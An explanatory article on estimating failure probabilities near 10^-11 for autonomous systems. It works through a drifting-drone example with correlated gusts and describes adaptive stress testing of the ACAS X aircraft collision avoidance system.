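# Estimating failure probabilities near 10^-11 in autonomous systems

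## Failure probability and how many simulated runs it takes to measure it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step, such as a drone that holds its position or a car's driving computer. Its failure probability is the chance that one stretch of operation ends in an event its designers want to prevent, usually a collision or a loss of control. Engineers need this number to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. They mostly estimate it by simulation, because waiting for real accidents is slow and dangerous.

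The standard way to estimate a failure probability is to run the simulation many times under random conditions and count the failures. This works well for a system that fails once in a thousand runs, but mature safety-critical systems fail far less often. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) uses a drifting drone as a test case. Its failure probability is close to 10^-11, or about one failure in 100 billion runs.

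### What happens in one run

The system under test is the autonomous system whose failures are being studied. It operates in a simulated environment. A run (or trial) is one simulated episode, from a starting state to a failure or a fixed end. At each time step, the system observes the environment and acts, and the environment receives a disturbance, which is a random input from outside the system such as a gust, a sensor error or another driver's sudden braking.

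Engineers usually treat the system as a black box, which they can run but not inspect, either because the maker keeps the design secret or, more often, because the design is too complicated to reason about, as with a neural network of millions of weights. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2021) contrasts this approach with formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but has trouble with large systems. Black-box testing works on almost any system, but it can at most estimate the probability of failure, not prove that no failure exists.

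That probability depends on a nominal model, the probability distribution that engineers assume for disturbances in ordinary operation. They build it from expert knowledge or recorded data. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues learned their model from recordings of US highway traffic. They note that the failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that such a model can be estimated.

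Some notation helps here. Let x_t be the disturbance at step t, and let x = (x_1, ..., x_T) be the whole sequence over a run of T steps. Let m(x) be the probability density that the nominal model gives to that sequence. If the model draws each disturbance independently of the others, m(x) is the product of the densities at the separate steps. Lipkis and Agogino also require that all the randomness sit in the disturbances, so that the same x always produces the same run. Then a function f(x) can record the outcome: 1 if the system fails at any point in the run, 0 if it does not. A failure path is any x with f(x) = 1, and the failure probability is the average of f under the nominal model:

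p = E[f(X)] = ∫ f(x) m(x) dx

The average runs over whole sequences. This matters because a run can fail without any single disturbance being unusual. In a made-up example, a gust pushes a vehicle one metre left or right, with equal chance, at each of 20 steps, and the vehicle fails if it ends 16 metres or more to the right of its starting line. For that, at least 18 of the 20 gusts must blow right. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 211 do this, so p is about 2 × 10^-4. In a realistic simulation, the disturbances are continuous, and there may be several per step and hundreds of steps. Nobody can list the failing sequences, so p has to be estimated by sampling.

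### The cost of counting

Naive Monte Carlo draws n sequences from the nominal model, runs each one, and estimates p as the share that fail. The estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions it averages to p, however small p is. For small p, the problem is the spread around that average.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the first failure occurs after 1/p runs on average. The number of runs needed varies a lot, though, and 1/p runs still have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

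One failure is a poor basis for an estimate. The outcome of a single run is 0 or 1, with variance p(1 − p), so the share of failures among n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many failures occur and hardly at all on the number of safe runs. Solving the formula for n gives the number of runs needed for a relative error of ε, which Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, state as about (1 − p)/(pε²). A 10% relative error requires about 100/p runs, enough to see about a hundred failures. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

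Often no run fails, and the estimate of p is then zero, which is wrong for any system that can fail. Runs without a failure still give an upper bound on p. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np reaches about 3. So n runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n. A million such runs put p below about 3 × 10^-6, but they can't distinguish p = 10^-7 from p = 10^-11, because a million runs without a failure are likely in both cases.

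| p | Runs until the first failure, on average | Clean runs needed to show that p is below this value (95% confidence) | Runs for 10% relative error | Time for 10% relative error at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^3 | 3 × 10^3 | 10^5 | under 2 minutes |
| 10^-6 | 10^6 | 3 × 10^6 | 10^8 | 28 hours |
| 10^-9 | 10^9 | 3 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 3 years |
| 10^-11 | 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 | 10^13 | about 320 years |

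A thousand runs per second is optimistic for a simulator with realistic physics or camera images. The photo-realistic driving simulator of O'Kelly and colleagues ran at up to 30 times real time on each processor. At that speed, a ten-second scenario takes a third of a second, and 10^13 of them would take one processor roughly 100,000 years. Adding processors divides the time, but the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to p, so each tenfold improvement in safety requires ten times as much computation. According to López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, naive Monte Carlo starts to have difficulty at probabilities of around 10^-6.

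### Finding, describing and estimating failures

People test a system for different reasons, and a method that serves one of them can be useless for another.

Finding a failure, which the literature calls falsification, means producing any x with f(x) = 1. This is what a developer looking for bugs needs. It does not require a nominal model, so the failure it finds may be very unlikely to occur. Norden and colleagues complain that falsification tends to return exotic scenarios that give developers little idea of what to fix first. A stricter version is to find the most likely failure path, which is the x with the highest m(x) among those that fail.

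Finding even the most likely failure path is little help in estimating how often the system fails. In the gust example, every failing sequence has probability 1 in 1,048,576, while p is 211 times that. With continuous disturbances, m(x) and p can't be compared directly, because m(x) is a density and not a probability.

Describing how a system fails means knowing the whole population of failure paths and how common each is relative to the others. The failure distribution holds this information. It is the nominal model restricted to runs that fail and rescaled so that it sums to one:

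m(x | failure) = f(x) m(x) / p

The distribution over failures gives each of the 211 failing gust sequences equal probability. About nine in ten gusts in those sequences blow right. The gusts are independent under the nominal model, but among the failures they tend to blow the same way. This correlation over time appears only when one looks at the failing runs alone, which is why Lipkis and Agogino can write that many systems fail through correlations nobody anticipated, even where the assumed disturbances have none.

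Adding a second hazard 16 metres to the left doubles the failure probability and gives the system two failure modes, which are groups of similar failure paths with a common cause. A search that stops after finding the drift to the right misses half the risk. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) raises this objection to methods that look for individual failures, and adds that efficient estimation often requires sampling around several modes at once. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) illustrates the problem with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must balance upright while random torques disturb it. In a comparison of 200 simulated trajectories, naive Monte Carlo produced only safe ones, while the proposed method produced failures in more than one mode.

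A regulator needs to know p, the probability that the system fails, but someone looking for bugs may not. O'Kelly and colleagues note that if we could draw runs from the failure distribution and weight them by the ratio of the original density to the failure density, the estimate of p would be exact, but computing that ratio requires p. Some methods can sample failing runs without knowing p, but those runs alone aren't enough to estimate it, because they show how failures differ from one another and not how many safe runs occur for each failure.

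### Distance to failure

The function f guides a search poorly because it returns 0 for practically every run, including those that come close to failure. Most methods that improve on counting therefore use a distance to failure, a number that falls as the system approaches failure and equals zero when it fails. Lipkis and Agogino define a run's distance as the smallest value reached at any time step. The vehicle in the gusts can fail only at the end, so one would use its final position instead. With the single hazard on the right, a run that ends 10 metres to the right has a distance of 6.

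For collisions, the usual measure is the miss distance, the gap between two vehicles at their closest. More complicated safety rules need more care. Corso and colleagues give the example of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. To compute a standard score called robustness, one takes the larger of two margins at each moment, horizontal separation minus 500 feet and vertical separation minus 100 feet, and then finds the lowest value over the run. The score is negative if the aircraft break the rule, so negative scores are set to zero to get a distance.

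Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically get a score of 1,500, which reflects only the horizontal gap. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large numerical values can dominate in this way. A poorly chosen distance measure can send a search in the wrong direction, although it doesn't change the failure probability p.

### Where such small numbers arise

Civil aviation is the best-known source of such low probability targets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, says that each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents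 at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10^-7 per flight hour for all systems together. They then assumed at most a hundred catastrophic conditions per aircraft and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gave 10^-9 for each. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas.

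The target applies to a single failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, and the FAA does not accept meeting it as sufficient evidence by itself. No single component failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its probability. The FAA also classes mistakes in design and code as errors, not failures, and relies on disciplined development to catch them in complex systems. So the target does not clearly apply to a controller that crashes once in a billion simulated runs because of a bug.

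Simulation gives a failure probability per run, while the aviation target is a rate per hour, and the two can differ by orders of magnitude in either direction. Suppose a ten-second run fails with probability 10^-11. If a flight is a continuous series of such runs, an hour contains 360 of them and the failure rate is about 3.6 × 10^-9 per hour, which is above the target. Suppose instead that each run represents a close encounter with another aircraft, that these encounters happen once in a thousand flight hours, and that one in a million ends in a collision. The rate is then 10^-9 per hour, although the per-run probability is 100,000 times larger than in the first example.

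For a condition that can arise throughout a flight, the FAA divides the probability per flight by the average flight time. If the danger exists only in one phase, such as landing, it divides by one hour instead, so that hours of cruise do not lower the calculated risk of landing. *Using Importance Sampling Monte Carlo to Analyze Aircraft Takeoff and Landing* (Ouellette, 2025) studies bad takeoffs and landings that have a very low probability per run for NASA's X-59 supersonic test aircraft. Road and flight tests cannot accumulate enough hours to confirm rates this low.

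### Alternatives to counting

Some families of methods search for failures. Optimisation methods treat the whole disturbance sequence as one input and adjust it to bring the system closer to failure. Path-planning methods extend a set of reachable simulation states toward failure, much as a robot explores routes to a goal. The method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) searches for the most likely path to failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

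Other methods can estimate a probability. One approach uses a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the system, to predict where failures lie and help choose which runs to simulate next, as in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023). Importance sampling draws runs from an altered distribution that fails more often and weights each run to correct for the change. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one failure path and makes a long series of small random changes to it, accepting or rejecting each by a rule that makes the chain converge to the failure distribution.

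Multilevel splitting copies the runs that get closer to failure and multiplies the probabilities of the successive stages to estimate the failure probability p. Norden and colleagues report that its relative variance (the square of the relative error) grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p. With that scaling, going from p = 10^-3 to p = 10^-11 with the same number of samples raises the relative variance less than fourfold, compared with a hundred-million-fold increase for naive Monte Carlo.

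## A drifting drone that fails about once in 100 billion runs

The drone problem of Lipkis and Agogino is simple enough to solve exactly, so it is a useful check on methods for estimating very small probabilities. A drone has to fly 50 metres to a goal at 10 metres per second, and it fails if it drops more than 15 metres. Its control system has already broken down, so nothing corrects its altitude. The flight takes five one-second steps, and at each step a random disturbance moves the drone up or down. The disturbances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre.

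### The exact probability

Let x_t be the drop at step t in metres, with a negative value for a rise. The total drop S is the sum of the five values. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances, so S has variance 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 metres. A 15-metre drop is therefore 6.7 standard deviations from the average. For a limit h, a step size σ and T steps, the failure probability is

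p = P(S > h) = 1 − Φ(h / (σ√T)) = 1 − Φ(15/√5) ≈ 9.85 × 10^-12

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. This is one failure in about 101 billion runs.

The formula uses only the final altitude, whereas Lipkis and Agogino describe a drone that must stay above the limit for the whole flight. The formula therefore misses runs that sink past 15 metres and climb back by the end, but including them would raise p by only about 0.1%.

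Ten million runs have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a single failure. Someone who repeated all ten million runs every day would wait almost 28 years, on average, to see one. The deepest drop in a batch of ten million is typically about 12 metres. A 15-metre drop is only 3 metres deeper, but it is roughly 10,000 times rarer than a drop that occurs once per batch.

### The likeliest way to lose 15 metres

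The nominal model gives a sequence of disturbances the density

m(x) = (2πσ²)^(−T/2) exp(−(x_1² + ... + x_T²) / (2σ²))

so the likeliest failure path is the one with the smallest sum of squares among those that lose 15 metres. For a given total, the sum of squares equals T times the square of the average step, plus the squared deviations of the steps from that average. It is smallest when there are no deviations. The likeliest failure is therefore a straight descent of 3 metres per step, with a sum of squares of 45.

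A single drop of 15 metres with four undisturbed steps has a sum of squares of 225. Its density is lower by a factor of exp((225 − 45)/2) = e^90, or about 10^39. Spreading the drop over more steps makes it much more likely:

| Steps that share the drop equally | Drop in each | Sum of squares | Density relative to the straight descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 m | 225 | 8 × 10^-40 |
| 2 | 7.5 m | 112.5 | 2 × 10^-15 |
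| 3 | 5 m | 75 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| 4 | 3.75 m | 56.25 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 3 m | 45 | 1 |

As with the 20 gusts in the earlier example, no single step of the most likely failure is extraordinary, because a drop of 3 metres or more happens in about one step in 740.

Many moderate disturbances are the likeliest route to failure here because the logarithm of the Gaussian density falls with the square of each disturbance. If the density fell off as exp(−|x|) instead, every way of dividing 15 metres among downward steps would be equally likely. With still heavier tails, such as those of the Cauchy distribution, the most likely failure would be one huge drop. The typical failure therefore depends on the chosen distribution, and real wind is not exactly Gaussian.

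The density of the likeliest path also gives most of the answer for p. Its exponent is −h²/(2Tσ²) = −22.5, and e^(−22.5) is 1.7 × 10^-10, about 17 times too large. The missing factor comes from the shape of the Gaussian tail. At a total drop of exactly 15 metres, the density of S is 3.0 × 10^-11 per metre. Beyond that point it shrinks by a factor of e roughly every Tσ²/h metres, which here is a third of a metre. Multiplying the two gives the approximation

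p ≈ [σ√T / (h√(2π))] × exp(−h²/(2Tσ²)) ≈ 0.0595 × 1.69 × 10^-10 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-11

which is 2% above the exact value. The same rapid decay means that failing drones barely fail: on average they end 32 centimetres past the limit.

### The large-deviation principle

The pattern of a small prefactor times an exponential of the cheapest path is very general. Large deviation theory is the branch of probability that studies it. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, define the principle for an average of n random variables. The probability that the average takes a value a must behave like e^(−nI(a)), in the sense that −(1/n) ln P approaches I(a) as n grows. The function I is the rate function, and for independent Gaussian variables with mean μ it is

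I(a) = (a − μ)² / (2σ²)

For a range of outcomes, such as every average drop of 3 metres or more, the value with the lowest rate function determines the exponent, because all the others are exponentially less likely. For the drone, that value is 3 metres. I(3) is 4.5, so five steps again give an exponent of 22.5.

The large deviation principle omits the prefactor, which matters less on a logarithmic scale as flights get longer. If the limit grows with the flight so that failure always needs an average drop of 3 metres per step, −(1/T) ln p is 5.07 for five steps, 4.82 for ten and 4.54 for a hundred, approaching the theoretical 4.5. But for the five-step drone, keeping only the exponent overstates the risk 17-fold, so the theory is better for explaining how failures happen than for calculating their probability precisely.

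The explanation extends from averages to whole paths. *Large Deviations of Irreversible Processes* (2021) describes a least-action principle. If a random process does something far from its expected behaviour, the most likely way it happened is the path that minimises the rate function over all the paths that produce the event. If only one path does so, the process will most likely have followed something close to it. For a continuous random walk with small noise, Schilder's theorem gives the rate function as half the integral of the path's squared speed. A straight line minimises this for a given drop in a given time, just as in the five-step version.

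Structural engineers use the same idea when they look for the "most probable point" of failure, the combination of random loads and material properties most likely to break a structure. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) uses it because small probabilities are often intractable to calculate directly. The idea is also why searching for the single most likely failure path can reveal a lot about how a system fails.

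### What the failing runs have in common

Lipkis and Agogino write that reaching failure in this problem requires "a high degree of time correlation". They draw the disturbances independently, so this correlation appears only among the runs that fail, as it does with the 20 gusts.

The disturbances in failing runs differ greatly from those in ordinary runs. In ordinary runs, the average step is zero, and 97% of runs contain at least one upward step. In failing runs, the average step is a drop of 3.06 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.90 metres, and about 0.16% of runs contain an upward step. Lipkis and Agogino use "time correlation" to mean this shared downward tendency.

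The usual correlation coefficient does not detect this because it measures how the steps vary around their own average, which in the failing runs already includes the lean. Any two steps have a correlation of about −0.24. It is negative because nearly all failing runs end just past 15 metres, so if one step drops the drone by 4 metres, the others need to contribute less. If every failing run lost exactly 15 metres, the coefficient would be −1/(T − 1), or −0.25. Someone who computed an ordinary correlation matrix from failing runs would find mildly negative numbers and could conclude that the gusts do not act together.

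Adding a ceiling 15 metres above the starting altitude changes the correlation between steps to about +0.90. Half of the failing runs now drift up and half drift down, so the average step among failures is zero again, and a downward first step almost guarantees that the other four also go down. The runs that drift down are the same as before, and the coefficient changes only because they are now mixed with runs that drift up. Measuring each step from its nominal mean of zero, instead of from the average among failures, avoids this ambiguity. The average product of two steps, divided by the average square of one, is then 0.90 with or without the ceiling.

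Burenev and colleagues consider many sequences of independent Gaussian noise, of which only those whose average equals some rare value a are kept. The longer the sequences, the more closely the kept ones resemble fresh independent noise with the same variance, centred on a. A failing drone therefore looks much like a drone in a steady downdraught of 3 metres per second, with ordinary gusts on top. The slight negative correlation arises because the flight is short; with 100 steps it would be −0.01. The result also suggests a way to produce failures on purpose. If a simulator adds this downdraught to every step, about half of its runs will fail, and importance sampling can then correct for the added downdraught.

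### When the gusts themselves are correlated

Time correlation can also be a property of the nominal model. Real gusts last, so a downward push in one second makes another more likely in the next. A standard way to represent this is a first-order autoregressive process, in which each disturbance keeps a share of the previous one:

x_t = ρ x_(t−1) + √(1 − ρ²) ε_t

Here ρ is the correlation between neighbouring steps, and ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The first disturbance also has standard deviation σ. The square root keeps every later step at the same size, so someone who looks at the steps one at a time would see no difference from independent noise. The total drop, however, now has the variance

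Var(S) = σ² [T + 2 Σ (T − k) ρ^k], summed over k = 1, ..., T − 1

Putting the square root of this in place of σ√T in the formula for p gives exact results for the drone:

| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Standard deviation of total drop | Failure probability p | Increase over independent noise | Runs per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 m | 9.9 × 10^-12 | – | 101 billion |
| 0.01 | 2.25 m | 1.4 × 10^-11 | 1.4 times | 70 billion |
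| 0.1 | 2.42 m | 2.9 × 10^-10 | 30 times | 3.4 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.34 m | 3.4 × 10^-6 | 350,000 times | 290,000 |
| 0.9 | 4.61 m | 5.7 × 10^-4 | 58 million times | 1,700 |
| 1 | 5 m | 1.3 × 10^-3 | 137 million times | 741 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in a plot of the gusts. It raises the standard deviation of the total drop by only 8%, as would making the gusts 8% larger, but this lowers the exponent from 22.5 to 19.2, which multiplies the probability by about 28. The rest of the increase comes from the prefactor. At a correlation of 1, the drone receives the same disturbance five times, so a single draw of 3 metres is enough to cause a failure. Negative correlation lowers the probability because each gust tends to undo part of the last. At −0.1, p falls to 1.8 × 10^-13.

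Correlation matters even more for longer flights. It multiplies the variance of the total, relative to independent noise, by a factor that approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) as the number of steps grows. For ρ = 0.5 the limit is 3, compared with a factor of 2.2 for the five-step drone.

Correlation between steps changes the most likely path less than it changes that path's probability. At a correlation of 0.5, the most likely way to lose 15 metres is to drop 2.6, 3.2, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.6 metres in turn. The middle steps contribute slightly more because they have correlated neighbours on both sides. Burenev and colleagues obtain the long-run version of this result for the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time counterpart of the autoregressive model. Paths with a rare average value behave like the same process centred on that value, so the typical route is again a steady drift.

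A controller that counters drift makes failure far rarer, but it also makes the estimated probability more sensitive to the assumption that gusts are independent. Suppose the controller cancels a quarter of the altitude error every second. With independent gusts, the chance of finishing 15 metres low falls to about 9 × 10^-25. The most likely failure now builds up toward the end, with drops of 2.2, 2.9, 3.9, 5.2 and 7.0 metres, because the controller has time to correct most of the early ones. A correlation of 0.5 between the gusts raises the probability to about 5 × 10^-13, an increase by a factor of 600 billion, compared with 350,000 for the drone without a controller. Correlation roughly halves the exponent in both cases, but halving a larger exponent changes the probability more.

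### What a tester misses by assuming independence

In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023), an earlier paper on a landing aircraft, Lipkis and Agogino warn that any amount of model error, such as neglecting "a small interstep correlation", can make a real failure mode undiscoverable. The drone example shows how far this is true.

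Suppose the real correlation between gusts is 0.5, but a tester assumes they are independent. Ten million simulated runs with the correct correlation would produce about 34 failures. The tester's ten million runs would almost certainly produce none, so the tester would miss the failure mode. The warning is justified in this case, although a correlation of 0.5 is not small.

With a real correlation of 0.1, the tester would probably find no failures in ten million runs under either model. The chance of seeing one is 0.3% with the right model and 0.01% with the wrong one. Noticing the difference would take about ten billion runs, which would produce around three failures under the right model and most likely none under the wrong one.

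"Undiscoverable" is also too strong for methods that don't rely on the nominal model producing failures by chance. The drone reaches the ground by drifting down under either model, and a program that searches for paths to failure can find that drift even if its model has independent gusts. In their later paper, Lipkis and Agogino cite this tolerance of model error as an advantage of searching with reinforcement learning.

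Estimation has no such protection. Someone who assumes independence and computes p exactly will get 9.85 × 10^-12, but if the correlation is 0.1, the real value is 30 times higher. More runs or a better sampling method would only give the wrong number more precisely. In the drone problem, this seems a more serious consequence of neglecting correlation than the one the 2023 paper emphasises.

The remedy can take little effort if suitable recordings exist. The standard error of an estimated correlation near zero is about 1/√n for n steps, so about 400 one-second steps, or just under seven minutes of data, are enough to distinguish 0.1 from zero if conditions stay the same throughout.

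### How correlated real gusts and sensor errors are

Measured wind does not behave like independent noise. Cole and Wickenheiser (2019), in *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations*, reviewed the wind models in studies of drone control and found several that used a constant wind, a sine wave or white noise. They say recorded wind does not match white noise, which is independent from one moment to the next and has equal power at all frequencies. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, makes the same criticism of the simulations used to train flight controllers.

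Aviation has had better models for decades. The two standard ones, named after Dryden and von Kármán, describe turbulence as random noise with a characteristic length scale L, roughly the distance over which a gust persists. Leahy (2008), in *Discrete Gust Model for Launch Vehicle Assessments*, gives the correlation between Dryden gusts at two points a distance d apart. For the component along the wind it is e^(−d/L). For the vertical component, which matters most to a drone that must hold its altitude, it is

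(1 − d/(2L)) e^(−d/L)

To turn distance into time, one assumes that the gusts stay frozen in place while the drone flies through them. The drone covers 10 metres between steps, so d = 10 for neighbouring steps, 20 for steps two apart, and so on. The low-altitude model in Cole and Wickenheiser sets the vertical length scale equal to the height above ground. Huang fixes the scale at 10 metres in simulations of a racing quadrotor 22 centimetres across. If the drone's altitude changes keep their 1-metre size but take on the correlations of vertical Dryden gusts, p becomes:

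| Gust length scale L | Correlation between neighbouring steps | Failure probability p | Runs per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.18 | 1.3 × 10^-9 | 790 million |
| 20 m | 0.45 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 990,000 |
| 50 m | 0.74 | 9.6 × 10^-5 | 10,400 |
| 100 m | 0.86 | 3.8 × 10^-4 | 2,600 |

At a height of 50 metres, a drone expected to fail once in 100 billion flights would fail about once in 10,000. The example was not meant to describe real weather, but the difference suggests that independence from one second to the next is a poor default assumption for wind, and that it can cause errors of many orders of magnitude.

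The gust models were made for large aircraft, but they seem to work reasonably well for small ones. Cole and Wickenheiser cite one group that flew a small drone on a moderately gusty day and another that recorded wind from a vehicle-mounted sensor. Both found good agreement with the models, with slightly more power than predicted at low frequencies. Low-frequency wind pushes the same way for longer, so this suggests more correlation than the models assume. *Physics Informed Reconstruction of Four-Dimensional Atmospheric Wind Fields Using Multi-UAS Swarm Observations* (2026) also treats the von Kármán model's low-altitude settings as validated for small drones.

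Even these models assume that wind is Gaussian and stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time. Huang notes that real wind is neither. It contains organised structures such as vortices and sudden gust fronts, which produce rare, large excursions that Gaussian models under-represent. These excursions could make a jolt as likely to cause failure as a drift.

Huang trained controllers under five levels of wind realism, from still air to a detailed fluid simulation, and tested each controller at every level. The results barely differed, and the best training wind was a model with isolated gusts that needed little compute. The force the drone could exert against the wind limited its performance. These results don't show that the choice of wind model is unimportant for estimating rare failures, because none of the five levels used independent noise and the experiment measured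 performance in ordinary runs. A controller can perform equally well on average in two kinds of wind and still have failure probabilities in them that differ by a factor of a million.

Sensor errors can persist far longer than gusts. A drone whose satellite receiver reads too high will hold the wrong altitude until the error passes. Navigation engineers often represent such errors with the autoregressive model above, using a time constant for how long the correlation takes to fall by a factor of e. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* (2025) notes that many methods for bounding position errors assume a known correlation structure, "which is rarely true in practice". *High-Integrity Modeling of Nonstationary Noise Processes for GNSS/INS Integration* deals with the harder case in which the correlation is uncertain and changes over time.

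A simulation in the 2025 paper shows why the correlation is hard to estimate. It generated 80 error records of 100 seconds each from one process with a time constant of 50 seconds. The true correlation between errors 35 seconds apart is 0.50, yet some records gave estimates below zero at about that separation. A 100-second record covers only two time constants, so it contains very little independent information. Seven minutes of data may be enough to detect a weak correlation between successive gusts, but not to measure one that lasts for minutes.

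In a further simulation with 2,000 such records, the paper bracketed the 50-second process between models with time constants of 10 and 90 seconds. For one-second steps, those correspond to correlations of 0.90 and 0.99. If the drone's disturbances had correlations in that range, p would vary only by about a factor of two, from 6 × 10^-4 to 1.2 × 10^-3, whereas it changes by a factor of 30 between correlations of 0 and 0.1. A rough estimate is therefore enough when the correlation is strong, but an engineer needs a precise one to support a claim that the disturbances are nearly independent.

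## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

A short calculation gives the drone's most likely failure, because its altitude is just a sum of disturbances. Most systems react to what happens to them, so finding their most likely failure requires a search in simulation. Ritchie Lee of NASA and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to do this search while the FAA was building ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system for aircraft. Their article *Adaptive Stress Testing* appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2020.

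A collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Large transport aircraft must carry one. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the system these aircraft already carried. The FAA supplied prototypes of ACAS X as compiled software, which the researchers could run but not inspect.

Each simulated encounter lasts up to 50 one-second steps. Two aircraft, both equipped with ACAS X, start in positions that are drawn from a statistical model of US radar tracks and likely to bring them close together. The pilots obey every advisory, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. Otherwise they fly as the radar model predicts, with random changes in speed, turn rate and climb rate as the disturbances. The sensors have no noise. A run fails if it ends in a near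 mid-air collision.

### Rewarding likely failures

The search looks for the disturbances that maximise

p(x_1 | s_1) × p(x_2 | s_2) × ... × p(x_T | s_T)

among the runs that end in failure. Here s_t is the state of the simulator at step t, and the density of each disturbance may depend on it. If it doesn't, the product is the density m(x) from the earlier sections.

Reinforcement learning needs rewards instead of a constraint. An agent plays the adversary, choosing a disturbance at every step, and it receives:

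- log p(x_t | s_t) for each step before the end
- a fixed reward R_E if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends safely, where d is the miss distance

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so the most likely failing run earns more than any other failing run. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough for the agent to prioritise failure. In the drone example, with R_E = 0 and distances in metres, the straight descent of 15 metres earns −27.1. A gentle descent of 5 metres, which stops 10 metres short of failure, earns −17.1, so the agent would choose it instead. The straight descent earns more only if R_E is above 10.

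The published plots measure the aircraft's miss distance in feet. If the reward does too, miss distance far outweighs likelihood until the agent finds a failure. For example, one near collision had a path density of 5.3 × 10^-18. The logarithm of that density is about −40, so the whole likelihood term counts only as much as 40 feet of separation.

### Choosing random seeds

The agent can't choose disturbances directly if the simulator hides them. Lee and colleagues instead let the agent control the simulator's pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, called a seed, into a fixed stream of random-looking values. At each step the agent picks a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from the nominal model. The simulator then reports the disturbance's density, the miss distance and whether the run has failed.

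The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the list of seeds chosen so far can stand in for the hidden state. The agent can return to any earlier moment by replaying the list from the start. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so an agent that finds a useful turn can't make it slightly sharper and can only try more seeds.

Monte Carlo tree search keeps track of which seeds worked. It builds a branching record of seed choices, and each run does the following:

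1. At each point already in the tree, the agent follows the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward collected from that point onward after choosing the seed, n is the number of times the agent has chosen it, and N is the number of visits to the point. The square root favours seeds the agent has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly.
2. If the agent has tried fewer than kN^α seeds at a point, it adds a new random one. With the published settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, this allows about 320 different seeds for the first step after 2,000 runs.
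3. When the run leaves the tree, the agent adds the new point and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. The agent updates the averages along the path and saves the run if it earned the highest reward so far.

The search can find a series of disturbances that all push the drone down because it can collect them one at a time. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 100 billion runs to see the drone fail because all the drops have to occur in the same run. A drop of 3 metres or more comes up once in about 740 draws, so a search that recognised and kept each one would need only around 3,700 draws for all five steps. Recognising them is feasible because the other four steps vary the final altitude by a standard deviation of just 2 metres, so the effect of a 3-metre drop on the average final altitude is soon detectable.

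A real tree search is less efficient than this because it spends many runs comparing seeds. It also relies on the miss distance to measure progress. If the early disturbances that lead to a failure don't bring the average run any closer to it, the miss distance provides no basis for keeping them.

### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. For the other 82, they could not tell whether the search had missed a near mid-air collision or the starting positions made one impossible. They also searched 100 encounters in which three aircraft fly toward the same point from equally spaced directions, using 1,000 runs for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 25.

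The paper then compares tree search with naive Monte Carlo on a laptop, giving both the same computing time because tree search does extra work per run. As the time limit rose to about 2,500 seconds, tree search found near collisions in more of the 100 encounters, while naive Monte Carlo found none. This shows that guiding the search helps, but not that tree search is the best choice, because the comparison included no other guided search.

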